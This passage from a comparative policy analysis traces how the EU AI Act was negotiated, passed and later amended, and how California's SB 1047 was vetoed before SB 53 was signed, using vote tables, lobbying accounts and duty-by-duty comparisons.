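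Two small European companies may have mattered more. The French start-up Mistral had 22 employees, but its adviser and chief lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. As minister he had called for more regulation, but in 2023 he helped organize an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications but not models, which became the German government's position.

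### The fight of November and December 2023

The trilogue talks on foundation models broke down in November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules and Parliament's negotiators walked out. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted a code of conduct under which developers would publish basic facts about their models, with penalties only after repeated breaches. Like Aleph Alpha and Microsoft before them, the governments argued in the paper that the risk comes from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself.

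The three countries have about 47 percent of the EU's population. With any fourth government they could have blocked the law, so Parliament could not ignore them. But they could not impose their view, because Parliament could refuse a text without binding rules, and with European elections due in June 2024, the act might then have had to wait for a new Parliament. The Commission offered a compromise that kept different rules for different sizes of model but, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) notes, weakened them overall.

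After more than 36 hours of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have transparency duties, but only those whose models exceeded a threshold of training computation would have to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers would evaluate their own models instead of undergoing compulsory outside audits, and could follow a code of practice to show that they complied.

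Corporate Europe Observatory considers this a victory for the companies, because most of the duties Parliament had wanted for foundation models disappeared. The group believed that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold at the time, so the strictest rules did not apply to either European start-up. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final act "perfectly manageable for us". The lobbying narrowed the rules considerably, but the law still has binding rules for foundation models, and France, Germany and Italy had wanted none.

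In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested 15 million euros in the company. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Mistral obviously had its own interest in light rules, though the timing made some people suspicious.

### Unanimous governments and a divided left

France and Germany kept pressing for changes after the deal. Germany gave way on 30 January 2024, when its digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal Free Democrats, dropped his objections. France was the last to hold out. On 2 February the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

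Reports differ on what France got in return. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) says France backed down on both of its remaining complaints, that the copyright rule was too broad and the computing threshold too low. In Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, French officials say that others listened to them. They say they secured regular updates of the threshold and a mention of business secrets in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law. Both accounts can be true, since the rules themselves hardly changed. France got enough to justify voting yes, as Häge's theory would predict, and had little to gain from voting no alone, as Novak's would predict.

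Parliament voted on 13 March 2024. The table gives the result by group, as recorded in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (center-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 | 97% |
| Socialists and Democrats (center-left) | 129 | 0 | 1 | 99% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80 | 2 | 7 | 90% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 | 91% |
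| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 | 64% |
| Identity and Democracy (radical right) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 77% |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 14% |
| Members without a group | 20 | 7 | 9 | 56% |
| Total | 523 | 46 | 49 | 85% |

The vote in Parliament counts as consensus because The Left, the only group with a majority against, was also the smallest. The theory that routine deals unite the center does not explain why the radical right also supported the act. The Council adopted the act unanimously on 21 May, according to Agence Europe (2024).

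Almost everyone claimed to have won. Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reports that Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, posted "Democracy one, Lobby zero", and that the Socialists and Democrats took the main credit. The companies that Breton said had lost were also satisfied. This is less surprising given that the Act pairs a rule with an exception on most subjects.

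| Subject | Rule | Exception or relief |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No social scoring, harmful manipulation, or sorting of people by sensitive traits from biometric data | Military, defense and national security uses fall outside the act |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Banned in general | Allowed, with authorization, to find victims, prevent attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes |
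| High-risk systems | Risk management, documentation, human oversight; some deployers must assess effects on fundamental rights | A company may conclude that its own system poses no significant risk, but must register it |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Open models below the threshold need not supply most of the documentation |
| Models above the computing threshold | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | A code of practice as a way to comply |
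| Small firms | The same basic duties | Lower maximum fines, simpler paperwork and priority in regulatory sandboxes |

Parliament's center and left had pushed hardest for the bans and the fundamental rights assessment. Governments obtained the exceptions for police and security. The relief for open models suited Mistral, which publishes many of its models, and President Emmanuel Macron had openly lobbied for it. Sandboxes were the main provision for promoting industry. The act offered companies no subsidies, so its wide support can't have depended on money for industry the way Korea's might have.

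The most disputed concession on high-risk AI let companies classify their own systems. Parliament and the Commission had each proposed a different version of it. Over a hundred civil society organizations called it a dangerous loophole, and Parliament's own legal service warned that it left producers too much discretion. The negotiators agreed to it in principle in October 2023, while public attention was on foundation models.

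### Reopening the act

The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. Most high-risk duties were to follow on 2 August 2026. The technical standards explaining how to comply were late, so companies could not prepare properly. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the package was meant to fix problems in implementation and reduce the regulatory burden.

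Parliament and the Council both accepted a delay, though Parliament wanted fixed dates and the Commission had proposed tying the start to when standards became available. They disagreed much more over products that already had their own safety laws. Parliament wanted the act not to apply directly to products covered by 12 such laws, from toys to medical devices. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who told German executives that the current rules were a "straitjacket" for industrial AI, also pressed for exemptions. After nine hours of talks on 7 May 2026, the Council accepted only the exemption for machinery, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The Commission may still add AI safety requirements to the machinery law.

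The final text has these main dates:

- The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late.
- Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late.
- National sandboxes are due by 2 August 2027, also a year late.
- A ban on AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. The scandal over such images from Grok prompted it.

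Companies must still register systems that they have judged not to be high-risk, a duty the Commission had wanted to drop.

Consensus in Parliament weakened as the package advanced. In March 2026 Parliament approved its own version by 569 to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to its record of the *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In June it approved the deal with the Council by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. The next table compares the June vote, as recorded by HowTheyVote.eu, with the vote on the original act.

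| Political group | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favor | Share in favor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 167 | 0 | 1 | 99% | 97% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 | 88% | 99% |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 | 84% | 90% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 | 76% | 91% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 | 17% | 64% |
| Patriots for Europe (radical right) | 20 | 6 | 51 | 26% | 77% (Identity and Democracy) |
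| Europe of Sovereign Nations (radical right) | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0% | New group |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | 20% | 14% |
| Members without a group | 9 | 14 | 5 | 32% | 56% |

The final totals understate the opposition. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reports that the Patriots first asked Parliament to reject the deal and lost by 468 to 135. Most of them then abstained on the final vote. A first-reading text needs only more yes votes than no votes, so a member who abstains can criticize the law without endangering the delay it provides.

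The Conservatives, the Patriots and Renew complained that the changes did too little to simplify the act, while the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen it. The Greens and The Left welcomed the new ban but said the EU had given in to blackmail. According to the ECR Group, the Conservatives had backed Parliament's earlier version in committee, so the Council probably lost the deal many votes on the right by refusing most of the product exemptions.

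National loyalties mattered too. French members had voted 65 to 7 for the act in 2024, but of the 73 who took part in the omnibus vote, only 7 supported it and 57 abstained. The abstainers included most French liberals and Socialists, whose groups as a whole voted yes (Szczepanski, *AI Omnibus*, 2026).

The Council adopted the amendments on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), they entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have started. As in Colorado, the approaching deadline pressured legislators to agree.

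### Agreement on substance, or a dispute deferred?

The 2024 majority had probably agreed on the law's substance. Parliament's research service says the omnibus postponed parts of the act without changing its core or its risk-based approach (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026, *Plenary round-up*). Legislators kept the bans and added another. They also kept the binding duties for the largest models, which three governments had tried to prevent in 2023. Some critics who wanted deeper cuts agree that little changed. In Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the technology trade association CCIA complains of "minimal improvements", and Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, calls the changes minor steps. Because the standards were still missing, even a firm supporter of the act had a practical reason to accept a delay.

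When the ambassadors approved the act in February 2024, Briganti (2024) wrote that the remaining doubts had been postponed to the implementation phase. This was possible because the act left many details to standards, guidelines and later Commission decisions. A government could vote for "human oversight" or "risk management" without knowing what either would cost its manufacturers. When the cost became clearer, they asked for more time and for exemptions. The consumer organization BEUC told Bracy that the omnibus rolls back key protections. By the time the act's main safeguards apply to hiring and lending systems, it will have been law for more than three years.

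The deferral view is more convincing for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models. Negotiators argued over general-purpose models in detail while the affected companies lobbied them, and their bargain has lasted. That is only moderate evidence of real agreement, however, because the Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026. The high-risk duties came under pressure once a much wider range of businesses had to prepare for them, including makers of machinery and medical devices. These companies are large employers with established industry associations, like the hospitals and banks that helped undo Colorado's first law.

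The EU has so far only delayed most of these duties, whereas Colorado deleted them. This is partly because Parliament and the Council must both agree to legislation. That requirement made the act hard to pass in 2023 and hard to weaken in 2026, when the Council refused 11 of the 12 product exemptions Parliament wanted. But a further delay would be easier to pass than a repeal, since it would let supporters keep the law and opponents avoid its costs. If the standards are late again in 2027, another delay will be the easiest compromise.

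## California's SB 1047: passed by large majorities, then vetoed

Every institution that could block the EU's AI Act took part in the talks that produced it. California requires no such talks, so a governor can stay silent until a bill reaches his desk. Gavin Newsom took no public position on SB 1047 while legislators approved it in nine votes between April and August 2024. By the time he vetoed it, the bill had divided AI companies, AI researchers and his own party.

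### What the bill required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. That number of operations is ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest rules. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, counted as its developer only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. Few start-ups spent close to $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning.

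The safety duties all concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A developer was not responsible if its model merely supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

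| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol that included tests for critical harm |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards |
| At release | Withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
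| Every year | Review the protocol, hire an outside auditor (from 2026) and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance |
| After a safety incident | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours |

The shutdown duty applied only to training and to copies the developer controlled, so a company that published a model did not have to be able to switch off copies that other people downloaded.

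The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that meant up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, in addition to any damages. A developer whose carelessness had neither caused harm nor posed an imminent threat faced only a court order to change its conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, describes this limit in *Guide to SB 1047* but omits the penalties for imminent threats.

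The bill would have let employees and contractors take safety concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if the company had broken no law. It would also have required developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Daniel Kokotajlo, a whistleblower who had left OpenAI, gave these protections as one reason for supporting the bill, according to The Markup (2024).

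The bill would also have set up two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor, would approve yearly updates to the computing thresholds. A consortium would design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. But the bill provided no money for CalCompute, and the consortium could not start designing it until the legislature funded the work in a later budget.

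### A quiet spring

Three organizations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write and promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies on catastrophic risks from AI, Encode Justice is a youth group, and Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that wanted the public to share in the benefits of AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, traces CalCompute to the third group. CalCompute seems to have entered the bill as part of a bargain between the sponsors, not as an offer to the industry.

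The sponsors presented the bill as protection against catastrophe, and its text included a warning about AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies listed risks as severe as human extinction. This focus on catastrophe kept the bill away from the disputes over race and discrimination that had divided the parties on earlier AI bills.

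The bill had few opponents at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's early analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, lists the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as opponents. It also lists many technology companies and labor organizations as supporters. No senator voted against the bill in any of the three committees that considered it, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May.

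Even so, the Senate's 32–1 vote is not good evidence of agreement between the parties, because Republicans may never have supported the bill. In the Senate's appropriations committee, all five Democrats voted yes and neither Republican voted, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047*. The Senate then had 32 Democrats and 8 Republicans. The floor vote was 32 in favor, one against and seven not voting, which matches what would happen if every Democrat voted yes and no Republican did. An official of Encode Justice later called the votes in both houses bipartisan, so at least one senator may have crossed party lines.

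### The opposition grows

Start-up founders, investors and prominent researchers began to campaign against the bill in early summer, after it had passed the Senate. Fortune (2024) reported in July that its critics included Andrew Ng, founder of the AI research group Google Brain; Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor; and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist. The critics considered the language too vague and feared that developers would be liable for what customers did with their models. They also argued that the bill would strengthen a few rich companies at the expense of start-ups and help China overtake the United States.

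The most technical dispute was over open models. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone can run and modify the model, and the company cannot take it back. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for a modified copy unless someone had spent over $10 million modifying it. A company such as Meta would have had to consider in advance how strangers might remove its safeguards. This would have been a burden on open release, though developers would only have had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety.

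Li made a weaker argument in Fortune that the shutdown duty would devastate open-source AI, although the final text exempted copies outside the developer's control. Nancy Pelosi and a group of California Democrats in Congress cited her article against the bill, according to a critic of Li quoted in Astral Codex Ten. The critic complains that neither they nor Fortune mentioned Li's billion-dollar AI start-up, which was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was fighting the bill.

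Supporters faced similar accusations. Opponents pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, held a stake in an AI company, and he gave up about $20 million in equity, according to Astral Codex Ten. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not make the claims false.

Many critics also thought the dangers were speculative. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that people didn't have to believe in killer machines to support the bill, because AI could also help hackers disable infrastructure or help someone design a biological weapon. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, agreed that the risks were serious enough to justify a law.

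Framing the bill around catastrophe had avoided one kind of conflict but invited another, among experts. Most legislators cannot judge for themselves whether a future model could help make a weapon, so they depend on experts. Because famous experts disagreed in public, a legislator could find a respected authority to support either vote.

### Amendments and company letters

Wiener amended the bill ten times, and the changes made its central duty steadily easier to meet. The first version required a developer to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. A later draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, required "reasonable assurance". The final bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law. Under that standard, a developer could be wrong about a model without breaking the law if it had acted as a careful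 company would.

The AI company Anthropic influenced the last round of changes. In July it wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it to hold companies responsible when poor precautions led to a catastrophe, instead of having the state prescribe and enforce those precautions beforehand. It also asked him to drop the Frontier Model Division. In August Wiener dropped the division and narrowed the state's power to seek penalties before any harm. He also removed the penalty for perjury, which had led some opponents to say that developers could go to prison over a mistaken safety report. He kept the audits and the safety protocol.

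On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, which slightly overstates Anthropic's position. The same day, OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that Congress should regulate the security risks of frontier models, and that SB 1047 might slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

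In his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. This answers the complaint that the duties were impractical, but the companies still had a reason to resist the bill, because a company can break or revise a voluntary promise without being sued.

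| Group | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | xAI; Anthropic, with reservations, after the amendments | OpenAI, Meta, Google |
| Researchers | Hinton, Bengio | Li, Ng, LeCun |
| Investors | Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman, Garry Tan |
| Associations and unions | The three sponsors; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce |
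| Democratic politicians | Wiener and most Democrats in the legislature | Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California |

OpenAI, Meta and Google all tried to stop the bill. That makes it hard to believe some opponents' claim that it was a plot by the largest AI companies to shut out competitors.

People in Hollywood supported SB 1047 for different reasons. Astral Codex Ten describes SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor as mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, which the bill did not address. A later open letter from people in the entertainment industry did discuss catastrophic risks. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, thought many of these allies simply disliked AI. He warned the safety movement that joining them would turn it into an ordinary left-wing cause.

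### The August votes and the quiet no

Opposition grew more slowly inside the legislature than outside it. According to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the first no vote in an Assembly committee came on 2 July. On 15 August the appropriations committee approved the bill 11–3.

The full Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's journal. Fortune (2024) reported 41–9 that day, which may be a count taken while members were still voting, since 41 is the minimum a bill needs to pass. Wiener's office announced 49–15. One member switching from yes to no would explain the difference, but the journal records no such switch for this bill, as it does for others that day. The office may have made a mistake.

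Another 15 members did not vote, and the vote record does not show which of them were absent and which were present but chose not to vote. An analysis of absences by CalMatters (2024) found that, by October 2024, 45 bills had died in the two-year session because non-votes left them short of a majority. Legislators withhold votes to avoid offending a bill's author or to keep opponents from using their votes against them later. Republican Assembly member Bill Essayli called not voting "a polite 'no'" in an earlier study of voting records by CalMatters (2024).

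Essayli was one of 15 Assembly members who did not vote on SB 1047. Two of the 15, the Democrats Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, missed the whole day's voting. The other 13 were at the Capitol. The Assembly passed one bill 77–0 just before SB 1047 and another 77–0 just after it, so most of the 13 must have chosen not to vote.

The next table compares the Assembly's vote on SB 1047 with CalMatters' averages for sitting legislators since 2017, which cover both chambers and include committee votes.

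| | Voted no, average | Voted no, SB 1047 | Did not vote, average | Did not vote, SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | under 1% | 11% (7 of 62) | 4.5% | 15% (9 of 62) |
| Republicans | 21% | 53% (9 of 17) | 12% | 35% (6 of 17) |

SB 1047 drew unusual dissent from Democrats, who almost never vote against one another's bills. A former Assembly speaker once told union members, in cruder words, that pressing the red "no" button marked a legislator as a jerk. More than a quarter of the Assembly's Democrats did not vote for SB 1047, counting the two who were absent. Closeness to the industry does not fully explain who they were. Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley, voted no, but Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto, voted yes.

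The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 30–9, with one senator not voting. Wiener's office reported the vote as 29–9. One Democrat had switched to the Republican Party earlier that month, leaving 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans. The totals again match a party-line vote, so the change from 32–1 to 30–9 probably reflects Republicans voting no instead of abstaining more than Democrats abandoning the bill.

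### Lobbying money and opinion polls

California's lobbying records cannot show how much anyone spent on SB 1047. Organizations that employ lobbyists must report their total lobbying spending every quarter and list the bills they tried to influence, but they do not have to break the total down by bill. Google and Meta each had an interest in many bills in 2024. Their filings can show that they lobbied on SB 1047, but any figure for spending against it is an estimate.

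Each side also commissioned polls, and the wording of the questions largely explains why the results conflict.

| Who commissioned the poll | What respondents learned about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | It would create a new state agency, expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and perhaps drive companies and jobs away | 28% | 46% |
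| AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation | It would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions | 70% | 13% |
| Supporters and opponents together | A description that both sides had accepted as fair | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's question was misleading, because the bill did not cover small start-ups unless they spent $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one. The AI Policy Institute's question described the bill more accurately but left out its costs. The jointly worded poll, which Astral Codex Ten reports, is the best of the three. It found strong support among Republicans as well as Democrats, although only 2 of the Assembly's 17 Republicans voted for the bill.

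Even a fair poll measures how people react to a description they have just read. Few Californians were likely to choose a governor based on SB 1047, while its opponents cared about it intensely, so a 62 percent majority gave Newsom little reason to fear vetoing the bill. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a press release from Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, overstates the polls by treating them as a mandate.

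### The veto message, claim by claim

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. His main objection in Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

Supporters found it hard to take seriously the objection that the bill left out small models. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody in the debate wanted them covered. The bill's opponents had demanded guarantees that they would not be, and the sponsors had gladly agreed. The thresholds protected start-ups and university researchers, who could not afford the audits. There is also a technical case for the thresholds, since the most capable models have usually been the most expensive, so new dangers are likely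 to appear in them first.

Still, the objection has some merit as policy. The Board of Frontier Models could have approved a lower computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum training cost was fixed in the law and would have risen with inflation. As training became cheaper, dangerous models could have fallen outside the law, and the board could not have lowered the minimum to cover them. SB 1047 would not have covered R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that rivaled leading American models. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million.

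The objection is much weaker as an explanation of the veto. Newsom did not propose a law for small models, and a year later he signed SB 53, which also puts its main duties on the largest developers.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards even to "the most basic functions". The bill's duties did apply regardless of a model's use, but they concerned only critical harm, so a developer did not have to audit ordinary outputs such as recipes.

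Supporters replied that regulating uses cannot prevent the harms they feared. A terrorist group that adapted a published model to make a weapon would ignore a law on users, so the developer is the last party in the chain that is likely to obey. This is a good answer for deliberate misuse, but it is less persuasive for accidents in, say, a power plant, where the operator knows more about the risks than the developer does.

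The two objections are also hard to reconcile, since one implies that the bill covered too few models and the other that it regulated the covered models too strictly. They are consistent only if Newsom wanted a law based on how AI is used, like Colorado's, which industry would also have opposed.

Newsom's third claim was that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, though he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. The bill already told developers to consider that institute's guidance, so the two approaches were compatible. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that acting early on limited evidence may produce useless rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared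 if capabilities jump. Newsom acknowledged both dangers but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

Newsom rejected a common industry argument, made by OpenAI and several members of Congress, that national security risks were a federal matter. He wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His veto message also omits much of what the companies had complained about, including open-source software, the audits and the risk of lawsuits over customers' misuse. It does not mention CalCompute either.

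### Reasons outside the message

Concern for California's AI industry is the best-supported explanation for the veto. In his veto message, Newsom notes that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worries about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. He had been more direct at a Salesforce conference on 17 September, where he said that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers, and that the state needed to stay competitive. He made these remarks in public before the veto, so they are better evidence of his thinking than accounts others gave afterward.

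Other Democrats also put pressure on Newsom, though how much it affected his decision is not well documented. Eight California Democrats in the US House, including Lofgren, asked him in August to veto the bill if it passed. Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". These statements made a veto safer for Newsom because he could reject a Democratic bill without appearing to side with Republicans, but he might have vetoed it anyway.

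The evidence about donors is more circumstantial. Astral Codex Ten focuses mostly on Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who helped organize technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to the campaign opposing it. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047. His motive is unclear even to his critics, since he had no more invested in AI than many others did. No document or witness shows that Newsom vetoed the bill as a favor to him. Wealthy donors were also on both sides, with support for the bill coming from Hollywood, another important source of money for California Democrats.

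The blog also reports a theory, based on unnamed insiders, that Pelosi opposed the bill to deny a victory to Wiener, who might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. This is little more than gossip. Pelosi represented San Francisco, where many AI companies and their investors are based, which is enough to explain her position.

Newsom signed over a dozen other AI bills in the month before the veto, on subjects such as deepfakes. His critics saw this as cover for the veto, but the signings also fit his stated preference for laws about specific, existing harms, so they do not help decide between the two explanations. His return in 2026 to the idea of requiring a way to shut models down complicates both.

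### A divided party and an unfunded computer

Democrats wrote and passed SB 1047, but others in the party lobbied against it, and Governor Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. The party gap in the Assembly was wide, but Republicans had too few seats to decide whether the bill passed. Broader Republican support would still have put Newsom in a much weaker position. If six of the 15 Assembly Republicans who voted no or did not vote had supported the bill, it would have had enough votes in both chambers, at least on paper, to override his veto.

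The industry's division helped the bill less than its supporters had hoped. Anthropic's letter and Musk's endorsement made it harder to claim that no AI company could accept the bill's requirements. But Anthropic's support was hesitant, and neither Anthropic nor Musk campaigned for the bill as hard as its opponents campaigned against it. The three large opponents probably mattered more than the two supporters to a governor worried about companies leaving.

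CalCompute did little to change this balance. The largest developers would have carried the bill's duties, and they already had more computing power than the state could offer. In South Korea, by contrast, many of the companies that took on duties could also expect subsidies, data and computing power. CalCompute was meant to help start-ups and university researchers, but they had no guarantee that it would be funded. Li opposed the bill even though she had spent years campaigning for public computing for universities.

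SB 1047 is a weak test of whether support for AI can win votes for safety duties, because it offered little to the companies it would have regulated. When Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025, he kept CalCompute but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophic harm.

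## California's SB 53: what changed after the veto

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, Democrats controlled both chambers each time, and both bills dealt with catastrophic harm from frontier models. The two bills are unusually close comparisons, but it is hard to isolate why their outcomes differed because the duties, the expert advice, the industry's position and the national debate all changed during that year.

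### The experts and the rewritten bill

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

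Wiener did not wait for them to finish. In spring 2025, SB 53 contained only two parts of the vetoed bill, CalCompute and whistleblower protections. A March committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists no opponents. The Senate passed this short version 37–0 in May. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists all ten Republican senators among the yes votes, but the bill did not yet include the safety duties that were added later.

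The working group published its final report on 17 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes it at length. The group, whose motto was "trust but verify", argued that AI companies know the most about their models' risks and should disclose how they assess and reduce them. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It also wanted independent evaluations, compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It suggested that whistleblower protection could cover people who reveal dangerous conduct that breaks no law.

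The report did not endorse any bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says that the report's recommendations mostly mirrored SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, but that it hardly discussed legal liability. The group also did not propose SB 1047's shutdown duty or its ban on dangerous releases, so the report resembled the bill less than the article suggests.

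On 8 July Wiener added the safety duties to SB 53. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he presented the expanded bill as a way to increase transparency and "advance an industrial policy for AI". The bill's sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) matched each main duty to a passage in the experts' report.

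### Duty by duty

The table compares the vetoed bill with SB 53 before and after its last amendments.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, summer drafts | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | Full duties above $100 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Who updates the threshold | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
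| Safety framework | Protocol that meets a standard of reasonable care, with a redacted copy for the public | Published protocol with specific detail on testing | Published framework that the developer designs and must then follow |
| Shutdown and release | Ability to shut a model down; no release if the risk is unreasonable | No such duty | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
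| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Liability for harm | Penalties and damages if a violation caused harm | No separate liability | No separate liability |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

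The largest difference is who sets the safety standard. Suppose a company's tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable, and a court could have decided whether it was. Under SB 53, the company must publish a summary of its assessment and follow its own framework, so it can release the model if that framework permits it.

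SB 53 also affects fewer businesses. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers planned to train a covered model, and SB 53 has no such rule. San Francisco Public Press counts only five companies that meet both of SB 53's thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

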